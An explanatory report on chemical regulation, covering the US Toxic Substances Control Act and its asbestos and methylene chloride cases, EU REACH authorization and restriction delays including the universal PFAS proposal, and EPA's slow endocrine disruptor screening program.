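Critics replied that if EPA could not ban asbestos, it could hardly ban anything. The agency had almost a century of evidence from workers sickened by asbestos, while for most chemicals it had only animal tests or nothing. Within days of the decision, environmental groups were arguing that it proved the Act inadequate, according to a headline cited by Nakayama (1992). The law professor Thomas McGarity warned in 1992 that courts were discouraging agencies from making rules by demanding exhaustive justification. The milder remedies were also limited, because a label on a new brake pad or a rule for the factory that makes it does little for a mechanic who grinds the pad down years later.

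The legal scholar Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter after EPA's failure to ban asbestos. EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under the Act's main restriction power until after the 2016 amendments. In 1994 it proposed banning small lead fishing sinkers but never finished the rule. It relied more on persuasion. In 2000, for example, 3M agreed under pressure from EPA to stop making PFOS, a long-lasting chemical used in stain repellents.

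EPA may have given up too easily. The judges sent the rule back for reconsideration and explained what was missing. They called EPA's work on brakes its most impressive and said they would have been tempted to uphold that ban if the companies had disputed only EPA's figures. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives EPA hoped to save, so a narrower rule for new vehicles, with a proper study of alternatives, might have kept a good part of the benefit. The court denied a rehearing, and the government did not take the case to the Supreme Court or issue a new ban.

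EPA's caution was still understandable. The agency had spent ten years on one of the best-documented hazards, and companies could have challenged a second ban in the same court. The ruling left bans possible but made them harder to justify, and EPA decided not to repeat the effort when it had tens of thousands of other chemicals to consider.

### What changed in 2016

Congress rewrote much of the Act in June 2016, with support from both parties and the chemical industry, which wanted to limit the spread of differing state rules. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk. EPA considers costs when choosing how to do this, but high costs generally don't allow it to leave the risk in place, though it can grant temporary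 exemptions for critical uses.

The amendments also let EPA order tests that it needs for an evaluation without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. And EPA now has to reach a decision on a new chemical's safety before a company can start making it. Previously, the company could start once the review period ran out.

Even the original Act required EPA to restrict a chemical once it found an unreasonable risk, but EPA could avoid that duty by never evaluating the chemical. The amendments set deadlines of one year to choose a chemical, three years to evaluate it and two more to issue a rule. With every extension, the process can take eight and a half years, and companies may then get more time to comply. The amendments also require EPA to keep at least 20 evaluations under way. At 20 evaluations every three years, EPA would need 150 years to evaluate 1,000 chemicals.

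In May 2026, EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, mainly used to make vinyl chloride for PVC, endangered workers in 15 of its uses, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). That finding means a final restriction is due by May 2028 unless EPA extends the deadline.

### A second asbestos ban

In March 2024, more than 32 years after losing in court, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. These included filters in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets in chemical plants, and some brakes. Some chlorine plants have up to 12 years to switch to other technology.

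The asbestos ban has gaps. Gelman (2026), in *Deadly Gap in Asbestos Rule*, explains that makers of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, must protect workers from asbestos gaskets and remove the gaskets within five years. Other chemical plants may leave installed gaskets in place until they wear out, possibly for decades, without protecting workers. The rule also doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings. EPA left such "legacy uses" out of its evaluations until a federal court ruled in 2019 that it could not (EPA, 2021). In late 2024, EPA found that legacy uses also posed an unreasonable risk, but it had still not regulated them two years later.

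Industry groups sued because they thought EPA's ban on chrysotile asbestos went too far, and a steelworkers' union and public health organizations sued because they thought it was too weak. The cases ended up in the Fifth Circuit. In February 2025 the court paused them for 120 days so that the new administration could review the rule, and in June EPA said it would reconsider parts of it, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm. EPA expected that changing the rule could take two and a half years. But on July 7 it dropped the plan and asked the court to resume the cases, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported. EPA said it would consider issuing guidance on workplace protections instead.

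By the hearing on June 1, 2026, EPA was defending the ban. The judges asked only whether the challengers had the right to sue, according to Borst (2026), in *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. Anyone who sues a federal agency must show standing, meaning that the agency's action has injured them or soon will. On November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the groups had properly shown standing. The industry groups' opening brief had devoted two sentences to standing and had not identified any member that the rule would harm.

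The ban therefore remains in force, 47 years after EPA first announced it was considering one. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to outlast an appeal. But the judges did not decide whether EPA had justified the ban, so the ruling is little help in predicting how the next one will fare.

### The burden that remains

A case about methylene chloride, decided two months earlier, is more informative. This solvent was common in paint strippers, and its fumes have killed dozens of American workers, many of them while refinishing bathtubs. EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, 2026). Paint companies and the chemical industry sued. *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2025)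 described the suit as the first challenge to the new type of rule that the 2016 amendments require. Shortly before the hearing, EPA told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025).

On September 15, 2026, a different panel of Fifth Circuit judges overturned both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it, citing legal errors and a lack of substantial evidence, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*. The judges objected to how EPA had assessed the risk, and Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, says the ruling means that EPA cannot discount evidence in its files without a strong justification. The ruling doesn't mean the solvent is safe. In 2020, during the first Trump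 administration, EPA had already found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses.

Congress removed the "least burdensome" test but kept the requirement of substantial evidence. EPA no longer has to show that every milder restriction would fail, but it must still prove the risk, and a company can keep a chemical on sale by finding a weakness in EPA's evidence.

EPA can also avoid a binding trigger by evaluating less. In April 2026 it was completing new procedures that would let it leave out uses and exposures it considered unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). This could save time on harmless uses. But people may be exposed to the same chemical at work, at home and in their drinking water, and an evaluation that omits some of these sources could miss a risk from the combined exposure.

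### How many chemicals has EPA restricted?

The table lists the restrictions on existing chemicals under the Act's main restriction power through 2024.

| Chemical | Year | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1976 | Ban that Congress wrote into the Act |
| CFCs | 1978 | Ban in most aerosol sprays |
| Dioxin | 1980 | Controls on disposing of contaminated waste |
| Asbestos | 1989 | Ban on most products, largely overturned in 1991 |
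| Hexavalent chromium | 1990 | Ban in air-conditioning cooling towers |
| Methylene chloride | 2019 and 2024 | Ban in consumer paint strippers, then a broader rule, overturned in 2026 |
| Five long-lasting chemicals | 2021 | Bans or limits on each |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2024 | Ban on remaining uses |
| Trichloroethylene | 2024 | Ban on all uses, in stages |
| Perchloroethylene | 2024 | Ban on many uses, controls on others |
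| Carbon tetrachloride | 2024 | Workplace controls and some bans |

EPA restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals in the 40 years before the 2016 amendments and ten chemicals in the eight and a half years after them. Asbestos is in both counts. The counts leave out voluntary withdrawals, limits on new chemicals and restrictions under other laws, so they understate what EPA achieved before 2016. They may also overstate what it has achieved since, because some of the recent rules may not last. The rule on trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, was still in court in August 2026, when a group of states defended it in a brief filed by the California Attorney General (2026).

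Courts can also push EPA to do more. In May 2026 another appeals court told the agency to reconsider its rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant and one of the five long-lasting chemicals, because the rule did not adequately address exposure through waste, recycling and sewage. The rule stays in force while EPA does so, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*.

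The burden of proof was one reason for the earlier inaction, but EPA also lacked money, staff and often political support, and lightening the burden did not fix that. Still, the five long-lasting chemicals suggest how much the burden mattered. Congress told EPA to skip the full risk evaluation for chemicals of this kind, which build up in the body and the environment, and to reduce people's exposure to them as far as practicable. EPA issued the rules for these five chemicals four and a half years after the amendments. The first rule based on a full evaluation, the chrysotile ban, took more than three years longer, although the evidence against asbestos was far older and stronger.

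## How does a chemical move from suspicion to restriction in the European Union?

European authorities can usually put a dangerous chemical on a public warning list about six months after announcing that they intend to, but restricting one normally takes more than five years. Listing a chemical requires only evidence of the harm it can do to people or wildlife. A restriction also requires evidence about exposure, costs and alternatives, and then a vote by national governments.

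Both procedures belong to REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a regulation that the European Union adopted in 2006. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) collects data and gives scientific advice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the main measures, and the member states vote on them.

### No data, no market

Under REACH, a company must register a substance with ECHA and supply safety data before making or importing a tonne or more of it per year. Larger quantities require more data. Officials call the registration rule "no data, no market". Unlike the US law of 1976, it also requires data on chemicals that were already on sale.

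ECHA first has three weeks to check whether a registration is complete, and REACH does not let it judge the quality of the data at that stage. *The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022) reports that a registration can pass if every field contains some text. The study, done for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, followed 1,109 chemicals through the system. It also reports that companies never updated 64% of registrations between 2008 and 2017, although REACH requires them to add new information.

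ECHA and national authorities then search these files for dangerous chemicals. At the end of 2021, the highest-volume group, substances that companies used in quantities over 100 tonnes a year, contained 4,552 registered substances. ECHA had not yet sorted 1,282 of them by the action they needed, and it wanted more data on another 1,768. Over ten years, national authorities had selected 388 suspicious substances for closer evaluation. Half of those evaluations were unfinished, and only three had led to a final control.

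### The authorization route

The first route is for "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer, harm fertility, disrupt hormones, or persist in the environment and build up in the body. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, submits a dossier on the substance's hazards. If a committee of national representatives agrees unanimously, the substance joins the candidate list, which is the public warning list.

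ECHA then recommends some of the listed substances for a second list, the authorization list. If the Commission and member states agree, they set a cut-off date after which nobody may use the substance without permission. Companies that want to continue must apply at least 18 months before that date. The burden of proof is on the applicant, which must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

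| Stage | Legal limit | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to candidate list | About 4½ months from receipt of the dossier | 6 months from the announcement |
| ECHA's recommendation to authorization list | None for the Commission | 23 months |
| Company's application to ECHA's opinion | 10 months for a draft opinion | 13 months |
| ECHA's opinion to the Commission's decision | 3 months for a draft decision | 16 months |

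Santos and colleagues calculated these medians from data up to 2022 and put the median for the whole authorization process at nine years and three months. The candidate list then had 223 entries, but only 59 substances had reached the authorization list. By mid-2025 the candidate list had grown to 250.

A slow decision on an application favors the applicant. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pointed out that companies that applied on time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides. One decision on DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic, came seven years after ECHA gave its opinion.

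### The restriction route

A restriction applies to every company and ranges from an emission limit to a complete ban on making, importing and selling a substance. To impose one, the authorities have to show that the risk is unacceptable. *Restrictions Roadblock report* (Hermann, Duguy and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Environmental Bureau and the legal charity ClientEarth, describes the steps.

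A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, announces that it intends to propose a restriction and then has a year to submit the dossier. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment has nine months to give an opinion on the danger, and its Committee for Socio-economic Analysis has 12 months to weigh the costs and benefits. The Commission then has three months to turn their advice into a draft law. A committee of member states votes on the draft by qualified majority, which gives larger countries more weight. Finally, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object.

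The legal limits add up to

12 + 12 + 3 + 3 = 30 months.

This total leaves no time for the member states to debate and vote, because that stage has no deadline.

| Stage | Legal limit | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement to dossier | 12 months | 18 months |
| Dossier to committees' opinions | 12 months, or 15 with an extension | 17 months |
| Opinions to published law | 3 months for a draft and 3 for objections, but none for the vote | 19 months |
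| Publication to start of the restriction | Set separately for each restriction | 18 months |

The whole process took a median of 67 months. The last 18 months are mostly a deliberate transition period to give companies time to change their products. Excluding this period, the process took a little over four years instead of two and a half.

By November 2023 the EU had adopted 28 restrictions in this way. The Commission later counted 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages of evaluation (EU Chemicals Platform, *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap*, 2026).

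### Where the delay builds up

Dossiers and scientific opinions tend to run a few months late, but the largest overrun comes after the scientists have finished. According to its *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry*, the European Commission took an average of 9.9 months to present a first draft of a restriction to the member states, 14.5 months for a decision on a company's application, and 14.9 months for an addition to the authorization list.

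Since a restriction typically took 19 months to get from the committees' opinions to publication, the Commission's first draft seems to account for about half of that time. Redrafting, the member states' vote and the final period for objections account for the rest. (This is only a rough split, because it compares an average with a median from a slightly different set of cases.)

In April 2022 the Commission tried to speed up the process with a "Restrictions Roadmap", a list of chemicals it planned to restrict first. Hermann and colleagues checked 22 of its entries four years later. Work had not begun on seven, and another seven were waiting for a Commission draft or the member states' approval. Only five restrictions were in force, and for those the Commission had overrun its three-month limit by 13 to 47 months.

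Hermann and colleagues say the Commission never met the limit for the chemicals on the roadmap. It has sometimes met the limit in the past, since its five fastest restrictions took an average of three months. But the five slowest took about 25 months, and the more recent cases look more like the slow ones.

They also estimate that delays on six of the entries caused more than 98,000 tonnes of pollution. About 84,000 tonnes of this is lead from ammunition and fishing tackle, so the total depends almost entirely on one proposal:

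44,000 tonnes a year × 23/12 years ≈ 84,000 tonnes.

The calculation holds only if a prompt draft would have led to an equally prompt restriction. But member states argued at length about the lead proposal, and hunters would probably have had time to switch to other ammunition before a restriction took effect. The harm from waiting is still serious, since officials estimate that lead in game meat lowers the IQ of 66,000 children a year.

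The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not control much of the timetable, that recent proposals covered more chemicals and uses, and that court rulings had forced it to reassess pending applications. It called three months "certainly unrealistic" for drafting a decision on an application. The Ombudsman still found in 2024 that the delays amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Commission fails to address delays in the authorisation procedure for chemicals* adds that the Commission refused to promptly reject applications with too little information, although rejection would have stopped those companies from using the substances.

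Santos and colleagues also give a much longer figure of 19 years and three months from the first data check to a restriction. They add five years for checking the registration, seven years for evaluating the substance and 20 months for choosing a remedy to the 67 months for the restriction itself. The five and seven years are assumptions, and these stages often overlap, so the total is better read as the time a chemical would take if it went through every stage in turn.

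### A warning before any ban

Adding a chemical to the candidate list immediately creates duties for suppliers but doesn't make the chemical illegal. If a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance, the supplier must tell business customers how to use the product safely and answer consumers who ask whether the substance is present.

Listing also warns companies that they may later need permission to use the substance. This can lead them to replace it even if regulators haven't proved that their products are dangerous. For example, a furniture maker can ask its suppliers for an alternative now, so that it doesn't have to explain to customers why its sofas contain a suspected hormone disruptor or redesign them in a hurry.

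It is uncertain how much use listing a chemical prevents. Companies update their registrations too rarely to show whether they use less of a chemical after it is listed. By 2022 there had been 248 applications to keep using substances on the authorization list, which seems few for the whole European Union and suggests that many users had stopped or switched. However, a supplier can apply on behalf of its customers, so one application may cover many users, and the legal cut-off date was probably a stronger motive than the original warning.

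Planning to restrict a chemical can also delay a warning about it. According to Hermann and colleagues, ECHA stopped considering some chemicals on the roadmap for the authorization route because it expected the Commission to restrict them. The restrictions did not arrive, so these chemicals had neither measure.

### Replacing one hazard with another

A company under pressure to drop a chemical may replace it with a close relative that regulators have not examined yet. The replacement is likely to work the same way, which suits the manufacturer, but it may also harm people the same way. When the EU restricted bisphenol A in till receipts, for example, some paper makers switched to bisphenol S, which the EU has since added to the candidate list too.

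The problem is especially severe with PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and withstand heat. Their strong carbon-fluorine bonds make them break down extremely slowly, hence the nickname "forever chemicals". Studies have linked exposure to some of them to cancer, reduced fertility and weaker responses to vaccines. About 10,000 PFAS exist, and companies make and use more than 1,400. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU approach to PFAS ("forever chemicals")* (2026) found that restricting one takes five years on average and often leads companies to replace it with another. It also concluded that "no data, no market" had remained largely theoretical for PFAS, because registrations did not contain enough information to assess the dangers of most of them.

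Restricting a whole group of chemicals prevents companies from replacing one member with another. It also lets regulators act before they have full data on every chemical. But they have to assume that the untested members resemble the tested ones, and manufacturers can nearly always point to one that seems safer or harder to replace.

A group of chemicals is easier to restrict if the restriction covers only one use. The EU has restricted PFAS as a class in firefighting foam, where authorities had to compare only foams. A wider restriction on bisphenols that harm the environment has stalled, and the proposal for one family of flame retardants covers fewer chemicals than campaigners expected.

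### The proposal to restrict all PFAS

In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed restricting all PFAS in all uses. They had announced their intention in July 2021, so preparing the dossier took 18 months instead of the permitted 12. They planned to ban PFAS after an 18-month transition, with exemptions of five or 12 years for many uses that lacked good alternatives.

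The size of the proposal slowed it down. PFAS are in raincoats, frying pans, medical devices, refrigeration and the equipment that makes computer chips, and each use has its own alternatives and costs. A public consultation drew more than 5,600 comments. The committees examined the uses sector by sector, but did not assess all of them in detail. According to LexBlog, the socio-economic committee's draft opinion recommended temporary exemptions for uses with too little information while they were assessed further.

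That committee adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, completing the scientific evaluation (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*). The evaluation took 46 months from the submission of the dossier, while the legal limit is 12 months, or 15 with an extension. The committee supported a ban with specific exemptions (Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”*, 2026).

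The Commission must now draft the restriction. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) said legislation was expected in early 2027. If the remaining stages take as long as they usually do, the EU will publish the final law around mid-2028 and the first bans will apply around the end of 2029, almost seven years after the five countries submitted their proposal.

Germany, one of the five, has since become less enthusiastic. In a March 2026 strategy for its chemical industry, it appeared to reject a ban on the whole group, according to LexBlog. It wanted separate treatment for fluoropolymers, a type of PFAS used in plastics and coatings, and unlimited exemptions where no alternative was foreseeable.

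The proposal has also affected other work on PFAS. The European Court of Auditors found that no new restriction on any PFAS had begun at EU level since the five countries made their proposal. Waiting may be sensible if the broad restriction succeeds, because a separate procedure for each chemical would waste effort. If exemptions severely weaken it or governments reject it, regulators will have lost years they could have spent dealing with the most dangerous PFAS individually. Some member states have already adopted stricter national rules.

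### Cost, uncertainty and speed

Manufacturers object that a broad PFAS ban would remove materials they need before replacements exist, and that Europe could lose factories to countries with looser rules. A chipmaker may need years to find a substitute and test it in every stage of production. Uncertainty is also costly, because a company can't easily decide whether to expand a plant without knowing whether its product will be legal in five years.

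The second complaint is partly an argument for faster decisions. A firm that sells PFAS-free coatings also has to decide whether to build a factory, and it can't count on customers switching while the restriction is undecided. But companies that make or use PFAS can keep selling their products during the delay, so they have less reason to want a quick decision.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, has asked critics to be patient with the roadmap. A Cefic spokesperson said in e-mc2.gr's *EU plan to ban up to 7,000 dangerous chemicals failing badly* that a plan of this size needed at least five years, or until April 2027. Campaigners reply that industry causes some of the delay. Hermann and colleagues say companies hold back information on costs and alternatives while ECHA's committees are working, then send it to the Commission when it is drafting the law. The Commission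 agrees that late information slows it down. The late submissions may be a tactic, as the campaigners believe, but some companies may discover problems only once they see what the restriction will cover.

The European Court of Auditors, which is more independent than the campaigners, shares much of their criticism. It recommended that the Commission speed up its decision on the PFAS proposal without prejudging the result. But its audit did not examine the economic effects of restricting PFAS, so it cannot settle whether a broad ban would be worth the cost.

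Santos and colleagues propose changing REACH so that official delay no longer lets companies keep using a dangerous substance. A substance on the candidate list would move to the authorization list automatically if the Commission missed a six-month deadline, and an application for authorization would count as refused if the Commission failed to decide on time.

An automatic refusal would punish applicants for the Commission's lateness. Companies such as Roche, Siemens and Abbott have applied to keep using certain detergent-like chemicals, mostly for medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and a refusal could interrupt the supply of a diagnostic test. A short extension for medical uses would reduce that risk, though other industries would soon ask for the same treatment.

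Any such change would require revising REACH. The Commission promised in 2020 to reform the regulation and planned to publish its proposal by the end of 2022. According to Hermann and colleagues, the revision was still pending in April 2026. In November the European Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission streamline its procedures for harmful PFAS, and set 2029 as the target date.

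## Why has US screening for hormone-disrupting chemicals led to so little regulation?

In 1996 Congress ordered EPA to screen pesticides for effects on human hormones. Thirty years later, no restriction appears to be based on the program's results. Only 52 chemicals have gone through the full first round of tests, which shows whether a chemical can interact with hormones. EPA has seldom ordered the second round, which would show whether a chemical does harm and at what dose. The law sets no deadline for ordering it.

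Hormones are chemical messengers that glands release into the blood. An endocrine disruptor mimics, blocks or otherwise interferes with them. Even a small disturbance during pregnancy can affect a child for life.

The 1996 law gave EPA until August 1999 to start a screening program for chemicals that act like estrogen, a female sex hormone, and required testing of all pesticide chemicals. In 1998, on the advice of a committee of outside experts and interest groups, EPA created the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program and went beyond the law's requirements by including androgens (male sex hormones), thyroid hormones and effects on wildlife. With drinking-water contaminants included, the program covered about 10,000 chemicals.

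The burden of proof can't be the main reason for the lack of restrictions here. Unlike industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a pesticide needs EPA's approval before sale, and its maker must be able to justify that approval for as long as the product is on the market (Federal Register, 2024).

### The two tiers

Tier 1 consists of 11 tests, five on cells or tissues and six on live animals. The full set costs about $800,000 per chemical and uses at least 520 animals. Tier 2 uses longer animal studies, some spanning more than one generation, to find out what harm the chemical causes and how that harm changes with the dose.

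A positive Tier 1 result is a signal. It may show, for example, that a pesticide attaches to the estrogen receptor, the protein through which estrogen acts on a cell. It doesn't show whether this injures a living animal or whether anyone is exposed to enough of the pesticide to matter. To decide that, EPA calculates a margin of exposure:

highest dose that caused no harm in animals ÷ dose that people receive.

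For the weedkiller DCPA, EPA wanted a margin of at least 100, made up of a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than rats and another ten in case some people are more sensitive than others. The highest dose that did not affect fetal rats was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. EPA estimated that the most exposed workers received 2.42 milligrams, so their margin was

0.1 ÷ 2.42 ≈ 0.04.

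Tier 1 evaluates only a chemical's potential to interact with hormones. It is not designed to produce a number for a risk assessment, although some of its animal tests measure effects that EPA could use in one, according to EPA's *Use of Tier 1 Data in Risk Assessment* (2015). Pesticide law also requires EPA to weigh a product's risk against its benefits. Under the program's 1998 design, a negative Tier 2 result overrides a positive Tier 1 result, so a restriction based on Tier 1 alone could later prove unwarranted.

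### From the first orders to the first results

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1996 | Congress orders the screening |
| August 1998 | EPA creates the program |
| October 2009 | EPA issues the first test orders |
| June 2013 | EPA publishes a second list, of 109 chemicals |
| June 2015 | EPA publishes Tier 1 results for 52 chemicals |
| October 2023 | EPA announces a plan to rebuild the program |
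| September–November 2024 | EPA demands hormone data on 24 pesticides |

EPA's first orders covered 67 chemicals and gave companies two years to supply the data, according to its *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program; Tier 1 Screening Order Issuing Announcement* (2009). Fifteen of the chemicals then dropped out. *News from the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program* (Cowles and Dix, 2015) reports that these were eight canceled pesticides and seven inert ingredients (pesticide ingredients other than the one that kills the pest) whose makers opted out. Most makers of inert ingredients chose to stop selling them for use in pesticides. The test orders may therefore have removed more chemicals from pesticides than the test results did, although some of the cancellations could have had other causes.

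EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP) Tier 1 Assessments* gives the results for the other 52. Twenty showed no evidence of interacting with any of the three hormone systems. Another 14 showed some evidence, but EPA already had enough information to conclude they posed no risk. EPA recommended Tier 2 tests for the remaining 18, but warned that a positive result did not mean a chemical was an endocrine disruptor.

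Five of the 18 chemicals needed studies relevant to human health. EPA later decided that three of the five did not need them, and by mid-2021 it was still waiting for data on the other two. Seventeen of the 18 chemicals needed wildlife studies, but EPA had ordered none. It had begun to reassess those 17 by a new method and concluded in a draft that none of them needed the studies. EPA did not apply the new method to the chemicals it had already cleared, so the reassessment could remove chemicals from the list for further testing but not add any.

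In 2023 EPA said it had finished reviewing all 52 chemicals for effects on humans. It still recommended wildlife tests for 17 of them but left those tests to future updates (EPA 2023).

The second list has produced even less. A congressional committee told EPA to publish it by October 2010 and issue 25 test orders a year from it. EPA published the list more than two and a half years late and had issued no orders from it by February 2021.

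### Two audits

EPA's inspector general, an independent auditor within the agency, found in 2011 that the program had not yet determined whether any chemical was an endocrine disruptor. The program also had no management plan and no measures of its results. EPA agreed to fix these problems and published a plan in 2014, but never finished updating it.

The second review, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021), found that EPA had kept its promises only at first. Nobody could produce a record of the annual reviews EPA had agreed to hold. The number of registered pesticides had grown from 890 in 1999 to 1,315 in 2020, and the 52 chemicals with Tier 1 results equaled only about 4% of the 2020 total. Some staff said that earlier leaders had told them to work as if the program had no funding, although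 Congress was still funding it.

### The lawsuits and the rebuilding plan

In 1999, plaintiffs including a labor union sued EPA for missing the deadline to start screening, and the case ended in a settlement (EPA 2015). In December 2022, farmworker and environmental groups also sued EPA. Alianza Nacional de Campesinas' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) alleged that EPA had failed to implement the program by August 1999 and had failed to test all pesticides.

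Ten months later, EPA published *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), which moves the collection of hormone data into the reviews that pesticide law requires every 15 years. When EPA decides whether a pesticide can stay on the market, it will also state whether the decision protects people from hormonal effects. The plan prioritizes human health and postpones most work on wildlife.

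EPA sorted 403 pesticide cases already under review, each covering one or more active ingredients. It had adequate estrogen and androgen data for 86 cases and divided the other 317 into three groups, based on computer models that predict whether a chemical acts on the estrogen or androgen receptor.

| Group | Model result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs of activity | 30 |
| 2 | No score available | 126 |
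| 3 | No activity | 161 |

EPA and the plaintiffs reached a final settlement in December 2024. By then, according to EPA (2025), the agency had demanded data on 24 Group 1 chemicals, though companies could request a waiver or rely on existing studies. The Center for Food Safety's *EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), a statement by one of the plaintiffs, welcomed the agreement as a landmark. The Environmental Protection Network's *Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), from a group of former EPA staff, criticized EPA's plan as much narrower than the original program.

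EPA has made slow progress on the other two groups. As of March 31, 2026, only seven entries in EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* recorded any action or conclusion. Only one of those was a demand for data, which EPA sent in January to the maker of the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. In August 2026, EPA still described the program on its website as being rebuilt (*Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP)*).

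### A restriction by another route

DCPA is the closest the program has come to a restriction. It was among the 18 chemicals that EPA recommended for Tier 2 in 2015, and EPA suspended it in August 2024 because of its effects on thyroid hormones. But EPA had noted signs of thyroid effects in rats in 1999, and it based the suspension on a study it had demanded under pesticide law in 2013, two years before the screening results came out.

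The manufacturer, AMVAC, had to submit the data by January 2016. In April 2022 EPA threatened to suspend the product because data were missing, and the thyroid study arrived that August (EPA). The study showed that DCPA disrupted hormones in fetal rats at a tenth of a dose that did not affect their mothers' thyroids. EPA published its assessment of the risk to workers and bystanders in May 2023 and spent most of the next year discussing safeguards with AMVAC.

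The suspension took effect immediately, whereas EPA expected an ordinary cancellation hearing to take at least 18 months. It was EPA's first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. AMVAC then gave up its registrations (EPA).

Ordinary pesticide reviews have dealt with hormonal effects more often than this case suggests. Between August 1999 and September 2009, EPA regulated 79 of 1,095 pesticides because of these effects. A review can end with a limit on exposure instead of a ban, so the 79 were not necessarily banned. In its latest assessment of the insecticide fipronil, for example, EPA mostly uses thyroid effects to judge how much exposure is safe.

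### Why the screening stalled

Slow validation explains much of the delay in the first decade. The 1996 law required "appropriate validated test systems", so EPA first had to show that the tests were reliable and measured what they were supposed to. It set up a subcommittee to advise on validation in 2001, according to EPA's *EDSP Chronology*, and issued the first test orders eight years later. But slow validation doesn't explain why EPA failed to order most of the Tier 2 studies its own scientists recommended in 2015.

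The program was also short of staff. In fiscal year 2021 it had $7.5 million and about four full-time employees, although the budget could have supported at least seven. Manufacturers pay for the tests, so EPA mainly needs people to write test orders and review the results. More money would have helped little while managers were telling staff to act as if the program had no budget. In 2025 EPA blamed the first Trump administration for giving the program little support and noted that presidential budgets had repeatedly proposed eliminating it. The inspector general's interviews support the complaint about the first Trump administration, but EPA had also issued no test orders for chemicals on the second list between 2013 and the end of the Obama administration.

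This neglect was easier because the law set deadlines only for starting the program and reporting to Congress. EPA says it met both, and notes that the law doesn't say when implementation must end. The instruction to issue 25 orders a year appeared in a committee report, which doesn't have the force of law. European officials have often missed legal deadlines on chemicals too, but a deadline at least gives outsiders something to enforce. Both lawsuits relied on the August 1999 deadline, and EPA demanded data on the 24 pesticides within two years of the second lawsuit.

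Also, no rule requires EPA to order Tier 2 tests after a Tier 1 result, or to restrict a substance after a Tier 2 result. If testing shows that a substance has an endocrine effect on humans, the law requires EPA to act "as appropriate" under its other powers. As with industrial chemicals, EPA can avoid this duty by leaving the tests unfinished. This legal design probably explains more of the record since 2015 than the science does. EPA used evidence of hormonal effects in 79 ordinary pesticide reviews, which, unlike screening, required it to decide whether and how companies could keep selling the product.

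The dispute over low doses is a weaker explanation. Toxicologists usually assume that a chemical's effects grow with the dose, so a dose below the lowest harmful one should be safe. Some scientists argue that endocrine disruptors don't always follow this pattern, because hormones act at tiny concentrations and a low dose may have an effect that a higher one does not. If they are right, Tier 2 studies could clear harmful chemicals. But the dispute is mainly about how to design and interpret these studies, and EPA never ordered them for most of the 18 chemicals.

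### Clearing chemicals, and doing it faster

Screening can be useful without leading to restrictions. After Tier 1, 34 of the first 52 chemicals needed no further hormone tests, which saved money and animals. Existing limits on a pesticide may also already protect people adequately from its effects on hormones. If a pesticide damages the liver at 1 milligram and disturbs hormones only at 10, a limit strict enough to protect the liver will normally protect against both. EPA plans to explain such decisions more clearly, which could settle some cases without new tests.

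The Silent Spring Institute's *Comment on EDSP near term strategies for implementation* argues that EPA's system for setting priorities checks for false positives but neglects false negatives. A negative result also applies only to the hormone pathways the models cover. Fipronil is in Group 3 because the models showed no activity at the estrogen or androgen receptors, but it affects the thyroid, which they don't cover. EPA evaluates thyroid data separately, so a chemical in Group 3 may still affect hormones.

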